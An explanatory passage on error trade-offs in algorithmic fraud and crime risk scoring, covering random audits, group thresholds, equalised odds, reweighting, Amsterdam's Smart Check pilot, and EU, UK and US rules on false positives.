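The most direct remedy for selective labels is to investigate some people regardless of their scores. The IRS did 13,500 to 15,500 random audits a year between 2010 and 2014, and these made up about 2% of its audits for 2014. Without them, neither tax study could have tested what audits would find if the models predicted a different outcome.

Random checks fall mostly on innocent people. In the example of 100,000 benefit claims, the agency clears 93,500 claims without knowing that 400 are fraudulent. If it checked 1% of these at random, it would find about four frauds and investigate 931 honest claimants, adding about a fifth to the 4,900 it already flags wrongly. Each fraud found would represent 100, so the agency would estimate that it had missed 400. With so few cases, though, the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 1,000. A larger sample would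 narrow that range but mean investigating more honest people.

An agency can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling some claims more heavily, such as those just below the threshold, and weighting each result by one divided by the claim's chance of selection. It can also make the checks less harmful by continuing payments while it checks a claim, asking for few documents and compensating people for their time. The IRS's random audits are much more demanding because they examine nearly every line of a return. Even so, Black and colleagues cite research showing that these audits miss some tax evasion by people with high incomes.

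Police can't reasonably search homes at random to improve a model, but they can train it on crimes that victims report and compare the results with surveys that ask random households about crime, including unreported crimes. Ensign and colleagues' correction also requires no extra searches, but it can't reveal crimes that officers are present for but fail to notice.

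## Can the errors be rebalanced between groups?

Random checks and better labels can remove errors that come from bad records, but if one group really does offend more often, at least one error measure must still differ between groups. An agency can influence which one differs by giving each group its own threshold, changing some decisions at random or reweighting the training cases. None of these methods gives the model new information about who is guilty, so improving one measure usually means more misses or more wrong flags.

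### A threshold for each group

Suppose an agency scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the scores are calibrated for both.

| Risk | Group A: guilty | Group A: innocent | Group B: guilty | Group B: innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 380 | 38 | 722 |
| 20% | 60 | 240 | 36 | 144 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 30 | 30 |

At r = 10 the threshold is 9.1%, so the agency flags everyone with a risk of 20% or 50%. They include about half of the innocent people in group A but only a fifth of those in group B. The agency can equalize the two rates by raising group A's threshold to 30%, or by flagging another 295 people in group B who have a 5% risk.

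| Policy | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Wrong flags | Misses | Total penalty at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 50.6% | 19.4% | 564 | 58 | 1,144 |
| Higher threshold for A | 19.5% | 19.4% | 324 | 118 | 1,504 |
| More flags in B | 50.6% | 50.7% | 844 | 43 | 1,274 |

Raising group A's threshold spares 240 innocent people from being flagged but misses 60 more offenders. This is worthwhile only if missing an offender in group A is less than four times as bad as flagging an innocent person, and the agency set that ratio at ten. The change also widens the gap in precision, which rises to 50% in group A and stays at 27.5% in group B.

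Flagging more of group B has the lower penalty, but it helps nobody in group A and puts 280 more innocent people under suspicion. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, Weerts (2026) warns of this "levelling down". Either policy would satisfy a rule that requires only equal false positive rates.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if a court wants equal false positive rates, setting a separate threshold for each group achieves them with the least loss of public safety. As in the argument for a single threshold, a court could improve any other rule by releasing low-risk people and detaining riskier people in their place. In this case, it could even detain more people in total without raising the false positive rate.

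The purpose of a flag affects which error rate is worth equalizing. *Case Study* (2020) describes a Los Angeles project that used predictions to offer social services to people likely to commit another misdemeanour. Among the 150 people with the highest scores, the model under-represented Hispanic people who went on to reoffend. Because flagged people were offered help, the harm fell on those the model missed. One option the project considered was to measure how many extra resources the programme would need to make the selection fairer.

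### Changing some decisions at random

Equal false positive rates don't guarantee equal true positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a stricter standard called equalised odds, which requires both rates to match across groups. Their method adjusts the model's decisions after training. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) explains that, in the simplest version, the new decision depends only on the person's group, whether the model flagged them, and chance.

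Take two more invented groups, C and D, each with 100 guilty and 900 innocent people. The model wrongly flags 20% of the innocent in both, but it catches 80% of the guilty in C and only 60% in D. To match them, the agency keeps 73.3% of the flags in group C, chosen at random, and flags 6.7% of the people in C whom the model had cleared:

hit rate = 0.733 × 80% + 0.067 × 20% = 60%

false positive rate = 0.733 × 20% + 0.067 × 80% = 20%

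The agency now misses 20 more offenders in group C. It still wrongly flags 180 innocent people there, but 48 of them were swapped in by lottery from among those the model had cleared, replacing 48 others. Nothing changes for anyone in group D.

An agency that has risk scores can limit random decisions to borderline cases. It sets two thresholds for a group, flags everyone above the higher one, clears everyone below the lower one and decides at random in between. But the result can never be better than what the model achieves for the group it predicts worst. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) shows that correcting a finished yes-or-no classifier can also fail, even if it was the most accurate one possible. A yes-or-no flag discards information about how risky each person is, so an agency should start from the scores.

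Hardt and colleagues measured the cost on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. They assumed that a lender profits only from people with less than an 18% chance of defaulting on some debt.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal chance of a loan for people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
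| Equal share of each group gets a loan | 69.8% |

The second rule, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, needs a different threshold for each group but no lottery. In fraud detection, the equivalent rule is an equal false positive rate, because innocent people are the ones with a claim to good treatment. Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender could no longer use its more accurate predictions for white applicants.

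Hardt and colleagues regard that cost as an advantage. A lender that loses money when it predicts one group badly has a reason to collect better data about that group. The argument is weaker for police, because the victims of missed crimes suffer most of the harm and can't improve the model. Even for lenders, Hardt and colleagues recommend their adjustment only when better data are no longer an option.

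### Reweighting the training cases

Developers can set the training weights by group as well as by guilt. The usual formula gives a case the weight

w = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / (share of cases with that group and that outcome)

Groups A and B together have 334 guilty people out of 2,000. If guilt were equally common in both, each group would have 167. Group A has 230, so each guilty person there gets a weight of 167/230, or 0.73. Group B has 104, so each guilty person there gets a weight of 167/104, or 1.61. By the same method, each innocent person gets a weight of 1.08 in group A and 0.93 in group B.

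Reweighting multiplies the odds that a model outputs, so it can have the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. If the model can tell the groups apart, a 9.1% threshold on the new scores is equivalent to a threshold on true risk of about 13% for group A and 5.5% for group B. In this example, nobody's risk lies between the old and new thresholds, so no decisions would change and the gap in false positives would stay the same.

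Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested reweighting on thousands of simulated data sets with accurate labels. In one set-up, 13.5% of a minority group were true cases, against 10% of the majority. Reweighting a logistic regression narrowed the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. But about three quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority, where the false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 extra misses for every 10,000 members. The minority's rate changes more because the weights pull both groups towards the overall average, which depends mostly on the majority.

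Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for all six types of model, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the effect of reweighting. With a decision tree, the two groups' false negative rates were nearly equal before reweighting, which created a gap of 4.3 points. Ionescu and colleagues had medicine in mind, where a missed case can leave a patient untreated. In fraud detection, the same shift would also spare some innocent members of the minority from investigation.

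### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model for screening real welfare applicants. Its caseworkers passed suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing the model, called Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening.

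Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reported that the city's stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to repay it.

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with likely stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. A score above 0.56 flagged an application as worth investigating. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee then checked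 whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the final decision.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error figures for the first version of the model. A false positive here is an applicant the model flagged whose application did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
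|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalize the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so every group should bear an equal portion of them. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

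The false positive share has its own weakness. Its denominator includes people who did have something to investigate, so equal shares can still leave innocent people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in another. The figures above imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

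By the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

The developers reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications that had warranted investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the rest. In tests, the two groups' false positive shares became nearly equal, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

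The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

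### What a score of 0.56 meant

Staff had judged more than half of the training cases to be worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged only about 7% of people, so, as with balanced training, the scores will be far too high for ordinary applicants.

The author's own calculation illustrates the size of the error. Assume that the scores were calibrated on training data in which exactly half the cases warranted investigation, and that the true rate among applicants was 7%. Multiplying the odds at the cut-off by the real odds gives

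(0.56 / 0.44) × (7 / 93) ≈ 0.096

which is a chance of about 9%. An official could easily have read 0.56 as "more likely than not", when the city was in effect treating a missed case as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. To flag only people with a true chance of at least 56%, it would have had to set the cut-off at about 0.94. The 7% is only the share that staff flagged, so the true rate could be higher or lower, and reweighting would have shifted the scores again.

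### Why did the pilot fail?

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A low threshold explains the extra investigations well. Raising it would also have improved precision if the model ranked applicants sensibly, but it would have led to more misses. The city could have caught the fault earlier by comparing how many applicants the model flagged with how many its staff flagged.

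The threshold less easily explains why the bias changed direction. Chance may have played a part. In an invented example, a model wrongly flags 96 of 800 men and 117 of 800 women, so the rate for women is 22% higher. If both groups had the same underlying risk of being wrongly flagged, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The applicants may also have changed since the earlier tests, or investigators may have judged them differently, since the city admitted that the label was subjective.

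Lighthouse Reports also points to the conflict between fairness measures, comparing the city's efforts to a game of whack-a-mole. That conflict explains why the gap in false discovery rates widened after reweighting. It can't explain the reversal in the pilot, because the city had equalized the measure that reversed. It also doesn't rule out a better model that narrows several gaps at once.

The evidence may never settle the question. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its split between training and test data. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the pilot applications, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the model.

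Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, objected that stopping meant returning to caseworkers with biases of their own. The city's promised report on those biases had been postponed several times by June 2025. Berkers's objection is fair, and it is a reason to test caseworkers as strictly as the model, but it does not show that the model was ready to use on people who needed the money.

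Other critics would have rejected even a model that passed every test. In 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned that balancing errors by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, later told reporters that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

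### Treating groups differently on purpose

Separate thresholds and equalised odds both require an official to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Dutch law generally forbids that when the group is defined by a characteristic such as race or sex. But it allows positive action, meaning measures that favour women or ethnic minorities to reduce an actual disadvantage, if the difference in treatment is proportionate. Weerts finds it hard to distinguish positive action from preventing discrimination when a model reproduces existing social inequalities.

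Reweighting avoids an explicit rule for each group when decisions are made, and Smart Check never received an applicant's nationality as an input. But its developers still used nationality to change the scores, so the legal question remains. Reweighting also requires developers to know which group each past case belongs to, and privacy law often restricts the use of such data.

Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, and none reported using technical methods to rebalance errors, so her study offers no example of a successful correction in a live system. Several were reluctant to try. The preferred approach was to find and address the cause of a gap, for example by collecting more data about a group the model predicts badly or by replacing a faulty label. One interviewee described a simpler remedy for people who are flagged because they often send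 in the wrong documents, which is to tell them in advance what to provide.

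## What do laws and regulators require about the balance of errors?

Few laws anywhere limit how many errors an agency may make. Dutch discrimination law, for example, restricts how an agency may shift errors from one group to another, but not the total. The standard of proof in criminal courts sets a threshold for convictions, not for the flags that start an investigation. For flags, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to measure and declare accuracy but sets no minimum, and British law mostly regulates procedure. Some American states have put error rates into their face recognition laws, though Virginia's figure limits misses instead of false matches. None of these laws requires an agency to state how many false positives it considers as bad as one miss.

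### What the EU bans outright

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data such as someone's job, finances or movements. Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices* describes an exception for systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

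That exception and the word "solely" keep the ban narrow. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples, permits reoffending scores for people in police detention or already convicted, but treats them as high-risk. It permits them because the detention or conviction rests on verifiable facts. By that reasoning, Durham's HART and Philadelphia's murder forecasts would have been legal. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission also thinks the ban doesn't cover predictions of administrative offences, so it may not apply to a model that looks for benefit or tax violations outside the criminal law.

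This rule doesn't depend on error rates. It prohibits even a very accurate prediction if it is based on a profile alone, but doesn't prohibit a poor forecast about someone in custody. This makes sense if the objection is to treating people as suspects because of what they are like, since more accurate predictions would still do that. Regulators had announced no enforcement action under the ban a year after it took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

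### Declared accuracy, but no minimum

The Act allows other risky uses if developers and users meet certain duties. The list of these "high-risk" uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers much of policing and public benefits. The examples in the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) help to classify borderline systems, but they don't bind the courts, and the guidelines were still out for consultation in May.

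| Use | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit claims for possible fraud | High-risk, even if an official makes the decision |
| Scoring a detained or convicted person's risk of reoffending | High-risk |
| Searching a police database for an unknown person's face | High-risk |
| Forecasting where crimes will happen, without profiling individuals | Not high-risk |
| Finding suspicious transaction patterns for the police, without profiling individuals | Not high-risk |
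| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the entry on credit scoring |

The first row would cover systems like Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that a flag influences access to benefits even when a caseworker takes over, because it can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension. Under the last row, a bank can block payments or close accounts based on a fraud score without meeting the high-risk duties that apply to credit scoring, although data protection law still applies.

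A recital to the Act also says that tax authorities' administrative work does not count as law enforcement, so the Act's law enforcement provisions would not cover most selection of taxpayers for audit. Another recital excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a European version of Michigan's MiDAS might fall outside the Act entirely.

The Act requires the systems it does cover to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Its *Article 9* requires them to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". These thresholds are pass marks for the test, and the Act gives no values for them.

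In the example of 100,000 benefit claims, a developer could correctly choose to declare an accuracy of 94.7% or a false positive rate of 5%, but an official could not tell from either figure that three out of four flagged claimants are honest. If the instructions leave the threshold to the agency, the declared figures may also be for a threshold that the agency never uses.

The public will be able to see more about benefits systems than about policing systems. Developers must put the instructions for most high-risk systems in a public EU database, but the Act exempts law enforcement systems from this. The Act also requires two competent people to confirm a face-search match before anyone acts on it, but national law can waive this requirement for the police if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

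In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Systems in use before then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city could therefore run an existing fraud model for nearly four more years before it had to meet the accuracy duty.

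The same regulation makes unequal errors easier to measure. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use data on ethnicity or health when strictly necessary to check for bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to the agencies that run those systems and to developers and users of other AI.

### Britain's rules on face matching

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In its leading case, Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police for scanning his face in the street. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. The force had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and its data protection assessment was inadequate. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its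 training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that the force still had its own duty to check.

The judgment did not find that the software was biased. It obliges police to investigate the software's errors but sets no acceptable error rate. The judges also declined to multiply the small intrusion on Bridges by the number of other people scanned, because they regarded proportionality as a matter of judgement rather than arithmetic.

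The College of Policing's national guidance sets a non-binding limit of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by, based on "operational experience to date". It lets the senior officer responsible for each force's system decide what is acceptable. In 2025, Wilding and Boffey reported in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* that no law told forces which threshold or software to use.

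The data protection regulator, the ICO, can inspect forces but has not set a threshold either. After auditing Essex and Leicestershire police, it said in March 2026 that every force should routinely test for discriminatory results, whether they come from the software's design, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. It also told the government that "clearly defined, objective requirements" in legislation could make police practice more consistent.

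In November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes a statute for police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to enforce standards. The Home Office says this body could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, and that independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race. A legal code of practice would set more detailed rules.

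The government has not committed to setting match thresholds centrally. The code could set them, but the announcement doesn't mention thresholds. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how national technical standards would emerge and who would judge whether a technology worked well enough. Parliament had not yet received the bill when he wrote. The Home Office's plan to let police adjust the new national database algorithm also suggests central control is less likely.

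Campaigners want a stricter or broader law. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a ban on live facial recognition, or at least for limits matching the EU's, which generally prohibit police from using it in public places. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the law to apply to HMRC and DWP, and to cover tools that profile people as well as those that identify them. A law limited to biometrics would not cover DWP's model for Universal Credit advances.

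### American orders and state laws

The best-known US action against false matches involved Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it sent more than 900 alerts for the same person from over 130 shops between New York and Seattle. Staff followed, searched and publicly accused customers who had done nothing wrong.

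In its case against Rite Aid, the FTC relied on a law against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. That test weighs harm against benefit much as a cost ratio does, but the FTC did not say what rate of false matches would have passed. It objected that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked its false positives afterwards.

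Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. After that, it would have had to test any new system regularly and shut it down if it couldn't control the risks. The chain closed its last shops in 2025, so nobody will learn how strictly the FTC would have enforced those terms. The order bound only Rite Aid, but it was also a warning to other retailers that failing to measure errors could itself be illegal.

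A few states have gone further and written numbers into law. Washington State requires agencies to report their face recognition system's rate of false matches and to explain how they will deal with any independently measured error rate above 1%. Exceeding 1% does not by itself require an agency to stop using the system.

Virginia's law, in force since 2022, requires any facial recognition algorithm that police use to have achieved at least 98% true positives in a federal test, with little variation between demographic groups. This limits misses in the test to 2% but sets no limit on false matches. A minimum for true positives alone can rule out a setting with few false matches and allow one with many. In the National Physical Laboratory's results for the British national database, a 98% minimum would rule out a threshold of 0.85, at which the software listed a wrong person in 0.2% of searches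 for someone not on file. It would allow 0.70, at which the figure was 32.6%. Virginia's law doesn't control which threshold a police force chooses, because the test applies to the algorithm and not to each force's setting.

Other American rules limit what officials may do with a flag. Virginia bars police from using a face match to establish probable cause for a warrant. Under a 2024 settlement with a man wrongly arrested after a face search, Detroit's police may not arrest anyone solely because of such a search, or because a witness picked the person out of a photo line-up held directly after one. The line-up rule addresses the lookalike problem in the Florida case. Michigan's unemployment agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy; an employee must examine the facts first.

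Procedural rules like these can prevent serious harm without anyone agreeing on an error rate. But they don't limit how many people are flagged, and an employee who approves every finding within a few seconds may still formally comply.

### A cap or a published cost ratio

Lawmakers who want to regulate the balance of errors directly could set a published cap on false positives, or require each agency to justify and disclose its cost ratio, r. A cap and a ratio lead to different decisions when the amount of crime changes. Lawmakers can also change the costs and leave the threshold alone, as Britain did when it made banks refund scam victims.

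The three thresholds in the benefit example flag 2%, 5% and 12% of honest claims and catch 60%, 80% and 90% of frauds. Two hypothetical agencies each handle 100,000 claims. One may flag at most 5% of honest claims and catches as much fraud as it can within that limit. The other has no cap and chooses the threshold with the lowest total penalty at r = 10.

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Honest claims flagged under a 5% cap | Honest claims flagged at r = 10 |
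|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,950 | 1,980 |
| 2% | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 10,800 |

The cost ratio protects honest claimants better when fraud is rare, because it rules out checks that seldom find fraud. When fraud is common, the cost ratio alone would let the agency flag 12% of honest claimants, which the cap prevents. An agency bound by both rules would have to use the stricter threshold in each row.

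A cap is easier to enforce because a court can compare a measured rate with a number. However, it would have to apply to each group separately to catch a high error rate in one of them. At a threshold of 0.80, the British database software would meet a 3% cap on searches that list a wrong person because its average was 2.7%, even though the rate for Black women was 9.9%.

A disclosure duty would make officials defend a value judgement that they now usually leave unstated. They would have to say what harms they had counted, which would expose an agency that counted only staff time. Auditors could check the published ratio against the flagged cases with the lowest scores. At r = 10, about 18 of the 200 claims just above the cut-off should turn out to be fraudulent. If only four were, the agency would be acting on a ratio of about 49 to 1. An agency could still publish a ratio of 50 to 1, give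 poor reasons and carry on, unless a court or regulator had the power to reject it.

### Flexibility and secrecy

Police and agencies have reasonable objections to fixed numbers. A force looking for a kidnapped child should tolerate more false alerts than one looking for a shoplifter, and blurred pictures may need a lower threshold than clear ones. British forces made a practical version of this argument when they persuaded police chiefs to reverse an increase in the threshold on the national database. A statutory cap could also stay in place long after better software had made it too generous.

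But rules can vary by purpose without letting the people who want more leads make each choice. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends putting general safeguards in a statute and detailed rules in secondary legislation, which ministers can update more easily. Those rules could set a higher cap for kidnappings than for thefts, and require a force to record its reasons before changing a threshold. Not all police leaders insist on making the decision themselves. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads national policy on facial recognition for the police chiefs, told Wilding and Boffey that whether forces should have to use a certain setting was not really a question for law enforcement.

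The case for secrecy is that offenders adapt. If DWP revealed which details raised a claimant's score, fraudsters could change their answers, and if a bank revealed that it never checked payments under £10, thieves could stay below that amount. This is a good reason to keep inputs and some cut-offs secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the false positive rate, since knowing that 5% of honest claims are flagged doesn't help anyone disguise a fraudulent claim.

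The miss rate is more sensitive, because people may be readier to cheat if they learn that an agency catches few frauds. Outsiders can sometimes calculate it from other figures. In the benefit example, an agency that published its precision (25%), the share of claims it flagged (6.5%) and the base rate (2%) would reveal that it caught about 80% of frauds (0.25 × 6.5 / 2 ≈ 0.8). It could avoid this by publishing only the false positive rate and giving the other figures to an auditor.

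The EU has created a way to carry out such confidential checks. Under the 2026 changes, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises AI products, which must request it from the developer or the agency if necessary. Inspectors could then examine a threshold without revealing it to fraudsters. Whether Britain's proposed oversight body can do the same will depend on the powers it is given.
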